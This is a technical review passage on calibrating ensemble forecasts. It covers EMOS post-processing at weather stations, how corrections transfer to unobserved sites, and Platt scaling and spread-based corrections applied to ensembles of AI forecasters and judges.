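Interpolation fails where a site differs sharply from its neighbours. Among the held-out stations, the largest underprediction was in Frankfurt and the largest overprediction was at Oberhaching, 15 km south of Munich. Scheuerer and Büermann suggested that the stations around Frankfurt did not reflect the city's warmth, and that the method wrongly extended Munich's warmth to Oberhaching. They also excluded the Zugspitze, Germany's highest mountain, from the data because it had too much influence on the estimated relationship between temperature and altitude.

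Other work has extended the idea. Scheuerer and Möller (2015), in *Probabilistic wind speed forecasting on a grid based on ensemble model output statistics*, interpolated wind corrections using annual mean wind speeds. Möller, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Spatially adaptive, Bayesian estimation for probabilistic temperature forecasts*, let the regression coefficients vary across the map as random fields.

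Interpolating separately fitted coefficients is hard, as Skøien, Bogner and colleagues (2016) explain for river flow in *Regionalization of post-processed ensemble runoff forecasts*. Near-duplicate forecasts make the weights hard to estimate, as in the 2005 EMOS study, so neighbouring stations can get quite different weights for no physical reason, leaving little pattern to interpolate. Skøien and colleagues therefore added a penalty for differing from the neighbours. The penalty worsened the CRPS by less than 5% in three quarters of the river basins.

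The interpolated parameters then agreed closely with the fitted ones, with an r² above 0.9 for 59 of the 72 combinations of parameter and forecast day. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalty itself pushes parameters at neighbouring locations towards similar values. Skøien and colleagues compared the parameters but did not score the forecasts at locations left out of the fit.

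### Learning the correction from site features

A forecaster can also let the correction depend on known properties of the site. The simplest version adds terms to the EMOS mean:

a + b × (ensemble mean) + g₁ × (altitude) + g₂ × (slope) + …

All stations share the same coefficients, but each gets its own correction because altitude and slope differ between stations. These features must be available at every station, including those without observations. A model that learns a separate adjustment for each named station has no adjustment for a new one.

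MeteoSwiss, the Swiss weather service, built such a system to forecast for any location in the country. *A global EMOS postprocessing for temperature and precipitation forecasts for any location* (Rajczak, Keller and colleagues, 2021) describes a single EMOS model trained on four years of forecasts for all stations together. The site features include elevation, position in a valley or on a mountain, and the direction the slope faces (Rajczak, 2020, conference talk). The CRPS improved by up to 30%, mostly in the mountains. Locally fitted corrections were still better at the stations.

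Neural networks do the same job with a more flexible formula. Rasp and Lerch introduced networks that turn any set of predictors into the parameters of a forecast distribution. *Lessons learnt from implementing a postprocessing suite for probabilistic seamless weather forecasts* (Spirig, Bhend and colleagues, 2022) reports that such networks outperformed EMOS in the Swiss system when there was enough training data, but that EMOS also worked with short records. On its page *statistical postprocessing*, MeteoSwiss lists wind as the quantity for which it currently uses neural networks.

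Site features can also be used to choose which stations to train on. For daily rainfall in Switzerland, Friedli, Ginsbourger and Bhend (2019), in *Area-covering postprocessing of ensemble precipitation forecasts using topographical and seasonal conditions*, fitted each site's parameters to the 40 stations most similar in altitude. They measured altitude on a 31-kilometre grid, which keeps the Alps but smooths away individual hills. They chose this measure because observations at 140 stations showed that the ensemble's average error changed steadily with it. Applying the measure at a new site requires no observations there.

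Friedli and colleagues then tested the method at 327 other stations. For forecasts one day ahead, the altitude-matched parameters reduced the CRPS by 4.5% relative to the raw ensemble, the same reduction as a local fit to a year of the station's own data. By the measure introduced earlier, the altitude-matched parameters closed the whole gap between the raw forecast and the local fit, while the pooled parameters reduced the CRPS by 2.3% and closed about half of it. A year of rainfall data is a short record for a local fit, and a fit to a longer record would have been harder to match.

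The advantage of the pooled parameters shrank at longer lead times, and from day three they made the forecasts worse than the raw ensemble. Much of the trouble came in summer and early autumn, when thunderstorms are frequent and even locally fitted parameters often made the forecasts worse.

Friedli and colleagues addressed this with a "pretest". Before correcting a site's forecasts for a given month, they fitted the correction to part of the data from similar stations and scored it on the rest, which covered the previous month and the same month a year earlier. If the raw ensemble scored better on those months, they left the site's forecasts uncorrected. The pretest reduced the CRPS by a further 0.4% one day ahead and 1.7% four days ahead, but made calibration somewhat worse. It needs no observations from the site itself, and they note that it could be used outside meteorology.

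### A comparison on German stations

In September 2026 Lakatos published the most direct comparison of these approaches. She scored the 48-hour forecasts in 2016, from March for temperature and over the whole year for wind. She used 69 training and 30 held-out stations for temperature, and 129 and 53 for wind. The table gives the CRPS for versions of EMOS that use only the ensemble's mean and spread. "Local" at a held-out station means using the parameters of the single training station whose recent forecasts were most similar.

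| | Raw ensemble | Pooled | Clustered | Local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Temperature (°C)** | | | | |
| Training stations | 1.141 | 0.992 | 0.973 | 0.858 |
| Held-out stations | 1.102 | 0.971 | 0.998 | 1.040 |
| **Wind speed (m/s)** | | | | |
| Training stations | 0.986 | 0.865 | 0.828 | 0.625 |
| Held-out stations | 0.966 | 0.841 | 0.835 | 1.074 |

Pooled parameters worked about as well at held-out stations as at training stations. They improved on the raw ensemble by 13% at the training stations and 12% at the held-out ones for temperature, and by 12% and 13% for wind. Local parameters did much worse when applied to the closest matching station instead of the one they were fitted to. For temperature, the improvement fell from 25% to 6%. For wind, a 37% improvement became an 11% deterioration relative to the uncorrected forecast.

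Lakatos did not fit local parameters to the held-out stations' own observations, so we do not know how far pooling closed the gap between the raw ensemble and a local fit there. As a rough guide, pooling closed 53% of that gap for temperature and 34% for wind at the training stations. A pooled correction is therefore clearly better than no correction, but fitting to a station's own record would improve the forecasts a good deal more, especially for wind.

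The evidence for clustering is mixed. Clustering did worse than pooling for temperature at held-out stations, and 0.7% better for wind. Lakatos did not test this small wind improvement for significance, since her tests compare each method with a neural network. The clustered wind forecasts also had a slightly larger mean absolute error than the pooled ones (1.167 against 1.153 m/s).

Baran and Lakatos found a larger benefit for wind, but their stations were on three continents, so a single set of parameters had to cover far more variety. Lakatos likewise suggests that the more elaborate methods are worthwhile in difficult and varied settings. Wind depends heavily on how exposed a site is, so even within Germany it is probably the more varied of the two quantities.

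### What transferred and what did not

The correction to the forecast's width transferred better than the correction to its centre. For temperature at held-out stations, pooling reduced the mean absolute error by only 3%, from 1.371 to 1.333 °C. The 12% improvement in the CRPS came mostly from wider distributions, which raised the coverage of the nominal 96% intervals from 61% to 95%. The clustered and local temperature parameters made the central forecast slightly worse than the raw ensemble's, with errors of 1.379 and 1.412 °C, but still improved the CRPS because they widened the distribution.

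The next table shows the effect of a badly wrong forecast centre, using the transferred local wind parameters as an example. It gives the coverage and average width of their nominal 96% intervals, with the pooled parameters for comparison.

| Wind speed | Coverage, training stations | Coverage, held-out stations | Width, training stations | Width, held-out stations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 59.3% | 59.0% | 2.4 m/s | 2.3 m/s |
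| Pooled | 93.7% | 94.5% | 5.6 m/s | 5.5 m/s |
| Local | 94.3% | 81.7% | 4.5 m/s | 4.4 m/s |

At the training stations, the local intervals were a fifth narrower than the pooled ones and contained slightly more of the observations. At the held-out stations, they were just as narrow but missed 18% of the observations.

Coverage was still much better than the raw ensemble's, even though the CRPS was worse. The CRPS worsened because the centre of the distribution became less accurate, with its mean absolute error rising from 1.183 to 1.426 m/s. A bias correction that is right for one site can shift the forecast in the wrong direction at another, while nearly every site needs a somewhat wider distribution.

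### Altitude and the limits of proximity

Lakatos also compared EMOS with three kinds of neural network. When all of them used only the ensemble mean and spread as inputs, pooled EMOS had the best temperature score at held-out stations, 0.971 °C against 0.989 °C for the best network, possibly because it was fitted to only the last 30 days. The networks were trained on about nine years of data, and without the date as an input they could not adjust for the season.

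She then added several dozen predictors, including altitude, coordinates, the time of year and forecasts of other weather variables. At held-out stations, pooled EMOS improved from 0.971 to 0.889 °C for temperature and from 0.841 to 0.769 m/s for wind. These gains are larger than any difference between pooling and clustering, but the comparison does not show how much came from the site features and how much from the extra weather forecasts. The best network was now slightly better than pooled EMOS for temperature, at 0.869 °C, but pooled and clustered EMOS both beat all three networks for wind.

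With the local parameters, the extra predictors improved the wind score from 0.625 to 0.595 m/s at the training stations but worsened it from 1.074 to 1.204 m/s at the held-out ones. Fitting a correction more closely to one place may make it less suitable for another.

One of the networks passed information between stations up to 50 km apart, regardless of altitude. It did poorly at the held-out Feldberg station, 1,490 m up in the Black Forest, where its CRPS was substantially higher than that of a simpler network that treats each station separately. At Erfurt-Weimar, which was also held out but had two training stations within 50 km, its mean absolute error was 17% lower than the simpler network's. Neighbouring stations are useful when they resemble the site, and being close does not guarantee that they do.

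For temperature, Lakatos also used altitude to combine forecasts. She mixed local EMOS with each of the three networks in a linear pool, which gives one forecast distribution weight w and the other 1 − w. She chose the weights that worked best at the training stations. The standard version uses one weight everywhere. Her altitude-aware version uses separate weights for stations below 300 m, from 300 to 700 m, and above 700 m, and an unobserved site takes the weight of its altitude group. The CRPS values below are for held-out stations, where local EMOS alone scored 1.066 °C.

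| Network mixed with local EMOS | Network alone | One weight | Weights by altitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 0.874 | 0.905 | 0.881 |
| Transformer (compares all stations with each other) | 0.869 | 0.871 | 0.861 |
| Graph network (links stations within 50 km) | 0.945 | 0.922 | 0.909 |

The altitude-aware weights were significantly better than the single weight in all three cases, by 1% to 3%. At the training stations the two performed practically the same. But for the simple network, both mixtures were worse than the network alone.

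The weights are a likely cause. Lakatos estimated them at stations where local EMOS had been fitted to the station's own record and scored 0.782 °C, so they weighted local EMOS too heavily at new sites, where it would score 1.066 °C. Weights estimated at stations excluded from the local EMOS fit would reflect its performance at new sites more accurately.

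## An equivalent correction for yes-or-no questions

EMOS adjusts both the centre and the width of a temperature forecast. A forecast for a yes-or-no question is a single probability, so a correction can only change that probability. The standard tool is Platt scaling, which does roughly what EMOS does to the centre. A version of Platt scaling whose slope depends on the ensemble spread comes closer to the full EMOS correction.

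### Platt scaling

Platt scaling works on log-odds. A probability p has log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)), which are 0 at 50%, 1.10 at 75% and 2.94 at 95%. At 25% and 5% they are −1.10 and −2.94. If L is the mean of the members' log-odds, the correction is

corrected log-odds = A + B × L,

and p = 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)) turns the result back into a probability. A positive intercept A moves every forecast towards yes. A slope B above 1 moves forecasts away from 50%, which forecasters call extremising, and a slope below 1 pulls them in. The hedging forecaster, who says 70% when the true figure is 90% and 30% when it is 10%, needs A = 0 and B = 2.59. Platt scaling with A fixed at zero is called temperature scaling. The "temperature" is 1/B and has nothing to do with weather.

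Researchers who combine human forecasts have long multiplied the mean log-odds by a constant. Alur and colleagues showed that this is Platt scaling with no intercept, applied to the geometric mean of the forecasts. An analyst fits A and B by minimising the Brier score or the logarithmic score on questions with known answers.

Averaging log-odds and averaging probabilities give slightly different results. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes an AI forecaster that makes five independent attempts at each question and records 50% for any attempt that fails. If four attempts return 95% and one fails, the failure lowers the mean probability by nine percentage points, but averaging log-odds lowers the forecast by only about four. However, a single forecast of 99.9% has log-odds of 6.9 and can dominate the mean log-odds, and a forecast of 100% has infinite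 log-odds. Murphy's system therefore limits submitted forecasts to between 2% and 98%.

Platt scaling with a positive slope never changes the order of the forecasts. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* that it lowered Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129 but did not improve the model's ability to rank likely events above unlikely ones.

### Letting the slope depend on the spread

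Platt scaling ignores disagreement. Five forecasts of 75% get the same correction as five widely scattered ones with the same mean log-odds. Murphy also tried a slope that falls as the attempts disagree,

max(f, 1 − c × s),

where s is the standard deviation of their log-odds, c sets how fast the slope falls, and f is a floor below which it cannot go. This slope never exceeds 1, so it can only pull forecasts in. Multiplying it by B allows the correction to work in both directions:

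corrected log-odds = A + B × max(f, 1 − c × s) × L.

Weather forecasting has a precedent. Messner, Mayr and colleagues (2013), in *Extending Extended Logistic Regression to Effectively Utilize the Ensemble Spread*, forecast the chance that the wind at a station in Vienna would stay below each of nine thresholds. They assumed that the wind speed, after a square-root transformation, follows a logistic distribution, which looks like a normal distribution with slightly heavier tails. For a logistic distribution with centre μ and scale σ,

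log-odds of exceeding a threshold t = (μ − t)/σ.

A larger spread should mean a larger scale σ, which divides the log-odds and so acts like a smaller slope. For example, if the centre lies 2 units above the threshold, a σ of 1 gives log-odds of 2, or a probability of 88%, and a σ of 2 gives log-odds of 1, or 73%.

Most earlier studies used only the ensemble mean. Several tried adding the spread to the formula as another term, but all except one dropped it because it did not improve the forecasts. Messner and colleagues explained that an added term moves all high-spread forecasts in the same direction, towards yes or towards no, when they should move towards the middle. In their data, the added term made the forecasts worse, while using the spread to set σ improved them by around 1%. They made σ an exponential function of the spread, which keeps it positive. The same approach would work here,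 with a factor of e^(−c × s) replacing Murphy's rule and no need for a floor.

The table matches the parameters to those of EMOS for interchangeable members. (The c in Murphy's rule is unrelated to the c in EMOS.)

| EMOS for a number | Yes-or-no counterpart | What it corrects |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept a | Intercept A | Forecasts that are too high or too low throughout |
| Multiplier b² on the ensemble mean | Slope B | Forecasts that vary too much or too little from case to case |
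| Fixed part of the width, c² | None of its own; a lower B has a similar effect | Errors that the members share |
| Multiplier d² on the spread | Rate c | Larger errors when the members disagree |
| None | Floor f | Overreaction to a very large spread |

Both corrections have four parameters, but with only one threshold, b² and c² merge into a single slope because the probability depends only on the ratio (μ − t)/σ. Doubling both μ − t and σ leaves the probability unchanged. Messner and colleagues could estimate b² and c² separately because they had nine thresholds for the same wind speed.

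### One ensemble, two corrections

Suppose five samples from an AI model put the probability of an event at 0.60, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85. Their log-odds have a mean of 1.094, which corresponds to a probability of 75%, and a standard deviation s of 0.51.

Alur and colleagues use a fixed slope of √3 (about 1.73), which raises the log-odds to 1.90 and the forecast to 87%. Murphy's rule, with invented values of c = 0.5 and f = 0.5, gives a slope of 0.75 and lowers the forecast to 69%.

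The two corrections move the same ensemble's forecast in opposite directions, and the five samples don't show which is right. If the true probability is 69%, raising the forecast from 75% to 87% adds 0.032 to the expected Brier score, while leaving it at 75% adds only 0.004. If the true probability is 87%, lowering the forecast to 69% adds 0.032, while leaving it at 75% adds 0.014. An analyst has to learn the parameters from outcomes, and in Murphy's data cross-validation selected no shrinkage.

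A combined correction with B = √3 and c = f = 0.5 would turn these five samples into a forecast of 80%. With the same mean log-odds, it would give 86% if the members nearly agreed (s = 0.1) and 72% if they were far apart (s = 1.2). Unlike Platt scaling, it can also change the order of forecasts. An ensemble centred on 70% with s = 0.1 would get 80%, while one centred on 75% with s = 1.2 would get 72%.

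### Where the analogy breaks

When the forecasts in a weather ensemble differ widely, EMOS can keep the centre at 12 °C and widen the distribution around it. A probability of 75% has no width to adjust, so the only way to express more doubt is to move it, usually towards 50% or the base rate, which changes the predicted frequency of such events.

One could instead attach a distribution to the probability itself, for example "about 60%, but perhaps anywhere from 40% to 80%". Dai and colleagues do this with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. In their model, nature draws a probability p from the Beta distribution, and the event then happens with probability p. The chance that it happens is

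P(y = 1) = ∫ p × Beta(p; α, β) dp = α/(α + β),

which is the mean of the distribution, and P(y = 0) is 1 minus that mean. The variance has dropped out. Beta(3, 2) and Beta(30, 20) both have a mean of 0.6, with standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.07. Both make the event 60% likely, so neither outcome is evidence for one over the other. Collecting more questions doesn't help if each has its own p, because the likelihood of the whole data set is then a product of terms that contain only the means.

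Dai and colleagues illustrated this with 30,000 synthetic questions drawn from three known Beta distributions. A neural network trained on the outcomes alone estimated Beta(1.4, 0.4) where the truth was Beta(50, 10). The estimate's mean was roughly right, at 0.78 instead of 0.83, but its shape was wrong. When the network also saw 1,000 simulated human forecasts per question, it estimated Beta(44.8, 9.1). However, the simulated forecasts came from the true distribution, and real people's forecasts may be spread too widely or too narrowly.

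Outcomes do reveal the variance of p when several events share the same value of p. The chance that two such events both happen is the square of p's mean plus its variance, which is 40% for Beta(3, 2) and 36.5% for Beta(30, 20). Repeated attempts by an AI system at the same task could provide such data, but an election happens only once.

The slope could still depend on the spread. Suppose events with an average forecast of 75% happen 85% of the time when the samples agree and 65% of the time when they disagree. This pattern can be detected from outcomes because it is a difference between the mean outcomes of two groups of questions. For yes-or-no questions, the spread is useful only if it helps predict how often the event happens.

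### Graded scores and other numbers

The analogy is closer when AI judges grade work on a numerical scale and the target is the grade an expert would give. A single expert grade then shows both the size and direction of the error. An analyst can fit EMOS in the form Lakatos uses for temperature, with one formula for the mean and another for the standard deviation.

As an invented example, five judges give an essay 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9 out of 10, so the ensemble mean is 7.4 and the spread is 1.14. Past expert grades have produced the fit

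mean = −0.5 + 0.9 × (ensemble mean), standard deviation = 0.8 + 0.7 × (spread).

The forecast for the expert's grade is then a normal distribution with mean 6.2 and standard deviation 1.6, which gives a 77% probability of a grade above 5. For an essay with the same average but a spread of only 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.94 and the probability is 89%. The spread again changes the probability of a yes-or-no event, but here the size of the change depends on the forecast's standard deviation, which the analyst can check against expert grades.

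Grades have a maximum and a minimum, so a truncated distribution may work better, as it does for wind. A scale with only a few grades needs a distribution over those grades. Judges built on different models may need separate weights. Experts also disagree with each other, which limits how narrow the forecast can be.

The answer to some yes-or-no questions depends on a number. ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters, includes questions such as whether a share price will be above its current value on a given date. Murphy mentions a prediction market on the price of Bitcoin, with thresholds from $30,000 to $150,000. For questions like these, a forecaster could ask the AI system to predict the number, apply EMOS and calculate the probability for each threshold from the resulting distribution. This usually isn't possible for questions about who will win an election or whether a proof is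 correct.

### When to push out and when to pull in

Averages of probabilities often need to be moved further from the forecasters' shared prior, such as the base rate, because the forecasters hold different pieces of information. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) explain why in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*. Each forecaster starts from the prior and moves away from it as far as their own evidence justifies. Averaging two forecasts counts the prior twice, which keeps the average too close to it.

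In their loan example, two analysts estimate the chance that a borrower will default. They start with no idea of the default rate, and each has seen two past loans. An analyst who has seen d defaults among n loans should forecast (d + 1)/(n + 2), so the first analyst, who has seen two defaults, forecasts 75%. The table gives the best combined forecast, which depends on whether the analysts saw any of the same loans.

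| Second analyst's forecast | Average | Best forecast, no loan in common | Best forecast, one loan in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 83% | 80% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 67% | 60% |

When the analysts share no loans, both averages need pushing out. When they share one loan, the average in the first row needs less pushing out, and the average in the second row needs pulling in. If the two had seen exactly the same loans, they would agree and the average would need no correction. The members of an AI ensemble probably share much of their information, since samples from one model come from the same training, though agents that search the news separately may find different evidence.

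The √3 slope comes from a theorem about this problem. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) looked for a rule that works reasonably well however much the experts' information overlaps, provided that each extra expert adds less than the one before. Their rule extremises the average, moving it away from a known prior by a constant factor that approaches √3 as the number of experts grows. With five experts, the extremised average guarantees 41% of the improvement over the prior that someone with all the experts' information would achieve, compared with 34% for the plain average. The best factor depends on the overlap, ranging from no extremising when the experts' evidence is identical to a lot when it is independent.

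The theorem gives only loose support for Alur and colleagues' use of √3. It applies to the average itself and to distance from the prior, while they multiply log-odds and so push away from 50%. The difference matters when the base rate is far from 50%. Lichtendahl and colleagues give the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. A 40% forecast of rain there is a bold one, four times the usual rate. A slope of √3 with no intercept lowers it to 33%, back towards the base rate. Stretching the distance from the base rate by the same factor on the log-odds scale raises it to 71%. In Platt scaling this requires an intercept of

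A = (1 − B) × (log-odds of the base rate),

or 1.61 in this case. The right intercept therefore depends on the domain's base rate, which is usually unknown when there are no outcomes. Neyman and Roughgarden also proved that without the prior, no method can guarantee much more than plain averaging does.

Forecasts need to be made less extreme when the ensemble members share an overconfidence that averaging cannot remove. Dai and colleagues found that seven LLMs were overconfident when asked directly for probabilities. Averaging three forecasts from Claude Sonnet 4 reduced its calibration error (the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency) only from 0.104 to 0.100. This seems to contradict Alur and colleagues' finding that LLMs hedge. In one of their examples, a model reasoned that a swimming record was more than 99% likely to stand through the week, then forecast 97%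 to allow for the unexpected. The two groups used different models and questions, and Alur and colleagues averaged ten agents that could search the news. We can't assume that a new system will be overconfident, or that it will hedge.

Murphy justifies pulling in with a different model, in which each attempt's log-odds equal the right value plus random noise. If the right values vary around a prior with standard deviation τ, the best estimate multiplies the distance between the mean log-odds and the prior by

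Kτ²/(Kτ² + s²),

where K is the number of attempts. For the five samples above, with τ = 1 and a prior of 50%, the factor is 0.95 and the forecast falls only from 75% to 74%. The factor also approaches 1 as K grows, because averaging removes random noise. This model therefore cannot account for overconfidence that all the samples share. Correcting that requires a lower B, which the analyst must learn from outcomes.

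The value that forecasts are pulled towards matters as much as how far they are pulled. Murphy's full version pulls towards a market price or the base rate when one is available. With the slope of 0.75 and a base rate of 20%, the five samples would give 61% instead of 69%. In Dai and colleagues' test data, 83% of events did not happen, so pulling every forecast towards 50% would have made many of the low ones worse.

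### What a transfer assumes

Carrying such a correction to a domain without outcomes rests on up to four premises.

1. The spread carries information. Among ensembles with the same mean, those that disagree more must be right less often than those that agree. Platt scaling doesn't need this premise, so it remains available if the spread proves useless.

2. Domains share parameters. The slope has a better chance of this than the intercept, because base rates vary so much. On ForecastBench, Murphy found base rates of 0% for tenfold jumps in armed conflict and 99% for the survival of swimming records. He also tried a version of Platt scaling with a common slope and intercept plus a small offset for each of the nine question sources. A new source would get an offset of zero, which amounts to using pooled parameters. But an offset only shifts forecasts towards yes or no, so it could not help if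 one source needed pushing out and another pulling in.

3. Analysts can recognise similar domains without outcomes. Only semi-local parameters require this, and the day-by-day matching that works for weather stations is usually not an option.

4. The link between forecasts and outcomes holds in the new domain. A forecast of 75% with a given spread must mean the same there as it did where the analyst fitted the correction. Even if every labelled domain agrees on the parameters, the unlabelled one may differ, for example because its questions are harder or because the model saw the answers to the labelled questions in training. A leave-one-domain-out test can check the second premise, but only outcomes from the new domain can confirm this one.

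## Does disagreement among samples or judges predict error?

A spread term can help only if a forecast deserves less confidence when the ensemble members disagree. In weather forecasting this is usually true to some degree, though in some weeks of the 2005 EMOS study the spread was nearly useless. Members of an AI ensemble disagree for different reasons, so success with weather is weak evidence that the spread of an AI ensemble will be informative.

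### What the spread measures

The runs in a weather ensemble differ in their starting conditions and, as *Combining predictive distributions for statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts* notes, often in their model physics. These differences represent known uncertainties, such as the exact temperature over an ocean with few instruments. The runs stay close together on a settled day, but when a storm is developing, small differences grow and the runs move apart. The spread therefore shows how much real sources of uncertainty affect the forecast on a given day.

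Repeated samples from an AI model come from the same training and usually answer the same question. They differ because the model generates text partly at random, which may also lead an agent that can search the web to different evidence. The spread shows how much the answer depends on this randomness. It can't reveal an error the model learned in training, because every sample shares that error. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) analyses forecasters in terms of bias, information and noise. Disagreement among repeated samples measures mainly the noise, which averaging already reduces.

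Spread can still be a useful warning. Murphy describes five attempts by an AI agent at a 2025 question about whether WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 1. President Trump had by then ordered the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico. The forecasts averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. In one attempt, the agent concluded that the site used static map images, which take years to update, and forecast 28%. In the other four, it missed this and its forecasts averaged 64%. The site did not make the change. If the agent had missed the static images in all five attempts, the forecasts would probably have been closer together and further from the truth.

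*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studies that worse case. It calls an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 random samples all have the same meaning as that answer. The spread is then zero, as it is when the model always gives the same correct answer. According to *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), which reviews this work, error detectors based on consistency do worse than chance on such errors.

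EMOS and Platt scaling can allow for shared errors only by applying the same correction to every case. Neither can identify the cases where the shared error is large.

### Shared errors across models

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so an ensemble of them might expose only some of the misconceptions that samples from one model share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. When models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

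Disagreement may still have been informative there. All 15 models were wrong on only 1.6% of the questions, while the majority was wrong on 15.7%, so at least one model had the right answer in about nine out of ten majority errors. How useful disagreement is as a warning depends on how often models also dissented when the majority was right, which may be often in a panel of uneven quality.

Disagreement among models may become a weaker sign of error as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even after allowing for other shared characteristics. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

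For forecasts of future events, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. This figure is hard to interpret because, if "error" means forecast minus outcome, facing the same outcomes is enough to make two forecasters' errors correlate. For example, if 30% of events happen and two forecasters issue unrelated random numbers around 30% with a standard deviation of 10 points, their errors have a correlation of 0.21/(0.21 + 0.01), or about 0.95, even though their forecasts are uncorrelated.

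Correlations between forecasts avoid this problem, but they reflect both shared skill and shared mistakes. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, the seven models' forecasts had an average correlation of 0.943. The best model was almost exactly as accurate as the bookmakers' odds (three-outcome Brier scores of 0.497 and 0.498), so much of the agreement may have been justified. Still, forecasts this similar leave little disagreement for a correction to use.

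Including members whose forecasts differ can improve an ensemble's average forecast. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), a test on questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus, Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy but was the hardest member to replace in the best ensemble, because its forecasts were less correlated with the others. This result does not show that disagreement on a particular question predicts a larger error.

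### A direct test of shrinkage

Murphy's experiment comes closest to testing a spread term on forecasts. It used the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, a system that searches the web for up to ten steps and then submits a probability. Murphy ran the system five times on each of 400 question-date instances from ForecastBench, covering 355 distinct questions and two dates in autumn 2025. Half the instances came from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and half from datasets such as share prices.

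Murphy chose f and c in the shrinkage rule, max(f, 1 − c × s), by cross-validation, leaving out one question at a time and scoring the rule on it. The best choice gave every question a slope of 1, which means no shrinkage. An earlier configuration that gave the system market prices and base rates led to the same choice.

This is evidence against that rule, but the spread may have contained information that the rule could not use. Suppose the ideal slope is 1.5 when the attempts agree and 1.0 when they disagree. The spread is then informative, but the best setting for a rule that can only reduce the slope below 1 is to leave every forecast unchanged. A fairer test would fit the overall slope B at the same time as c.

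The sample was also small for this purpose. Suppose that, among forecasts of 75%, the event happens 80% of the time when the attempts agree and 70% when they disagree. Adjusting the forecasts for this difference would improve the Brier score by only 0.0025. An analyst would need about 150 questions in each group, all with forecasts near 75%, for the ten-point gap to be twice its standard error. Murphy's 400 instances covered the whole range of probabilities, so the analysis could easily have missed a modest effect.

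### Spread depends on the system

Another of Murphy's experiments shows that the amount of disagreement depends on how the system works as well as on the question. In the full system, the model keeps a structured record of its current probability, the evidence for and against, and the questions still open. Murphy compared the full system with a version that searched the same way but kept no such record. The table gives results for market questions, with the spread on the probability scale and the Brier scores converted from Murphy's index.

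| Model | Spread without record | Spread with record | Brier score without record | Brier score with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.094 | 0.030 | 0.045 | 0.025 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.105 | 0.032 | 0.044 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | slightly higher | 0.038 | 0.041 |

The record cut the spread by more than two thirds for the two Gemini models and made their forecasts more accurate. For GPT-5.4, the spread rose slightly, and the change in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance.

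A reduction in noise explains only a small part of the improvement. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.094 adds roughly 0.094²/5, or 0.002, to the Brier score of a five-attempt mean, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell by 0.020. So most of the error that disappeared must have been shared across the attempts. Murphy suggests that the record may have led to better search queries, but could not test this.

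A value of c fitted to one version of a system may therefore be wrong for the next. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, a spread of 0.06 was well below average without the record and twice the average with it. Rewording a prompt can have a similar effect. In *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025) asked AI judges to compare 336 pairs of translations that human raters considered equally good. Gemini 2.5 Flash called 12% of the pairs ties under one wording of the instructions and 38% under another.

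Reasoning before answering can also narrow the spread. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) had AI judges score responses from 1 to 9 and recorded the probability they gave to each score. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's distribution averaged 0.103 when it scored directly and 0.039 when it wrote an explanation first. The spread is smaller after an explanation because the judge then gives nearly all the probability to the score that follows from that line of reasoning.

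The narrower distributions were often less useful. When the mean of the distribution was used as the score, judges that scored directly were more accurate than judges that reasoned first in 30 of 40 comparisons. The difference was small for GPT-4o (88.0% against 87.4% on one benchmark) and larger for Llama 3.1 8B (79.3% against 72.7%). Reasoning usually helped when judges had to name the better of two responses without scoring them. These judge models are now old, and the spread was measured from a single explanation. Sampling several explanations would recover some of the lost variation.

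Even then, agreement among reasoning samples may be weaker evidence than it looks. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same models across five benchmarks and 74,944 samples. In all ten comparisons, two independently drawn wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. A higher probability given by a model to its own answer predicted correctness with reasoning off, but error with reasoning on. A correction fitted in one mode could therefore make forecasts worse in the other.

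### Predicting error and improving forecasts

The Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator of Dai and colleagues is a small language model that reads a question and one initial forecast, then predicts a mixture of five Beta distributions for the event's probability. The mixture's mean is the corrected forecast, and its variance is meant to measure how uncertain that forecast is.

Because yes-or-no outcomes cannot determine the variance, Dai and colleagues also trained the calibrator to match human forecasts. For Metaculus questions, they used individual people's forecasts. Polymarket, a prediction market, provides only prices, so for its questions they used the distribution of prices over time. The variance therefore represents disagreement between people for Metaculus questions and changes of opinion for Polymarket questions.

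The calibrator was trained on 7,824 questions and tested on 1,614 later ones. The table gives Brier scores. "Average" means the mean of three forecasts for Claude Sonnet 4 and of ten for each of the other models.

| Model | One forecast | Average | Platt scaling | Calibrator, outcomes only | Calibrator, outcomes and human forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.146 | 0.143 | 0.129 | 0.128 | 0.125 |
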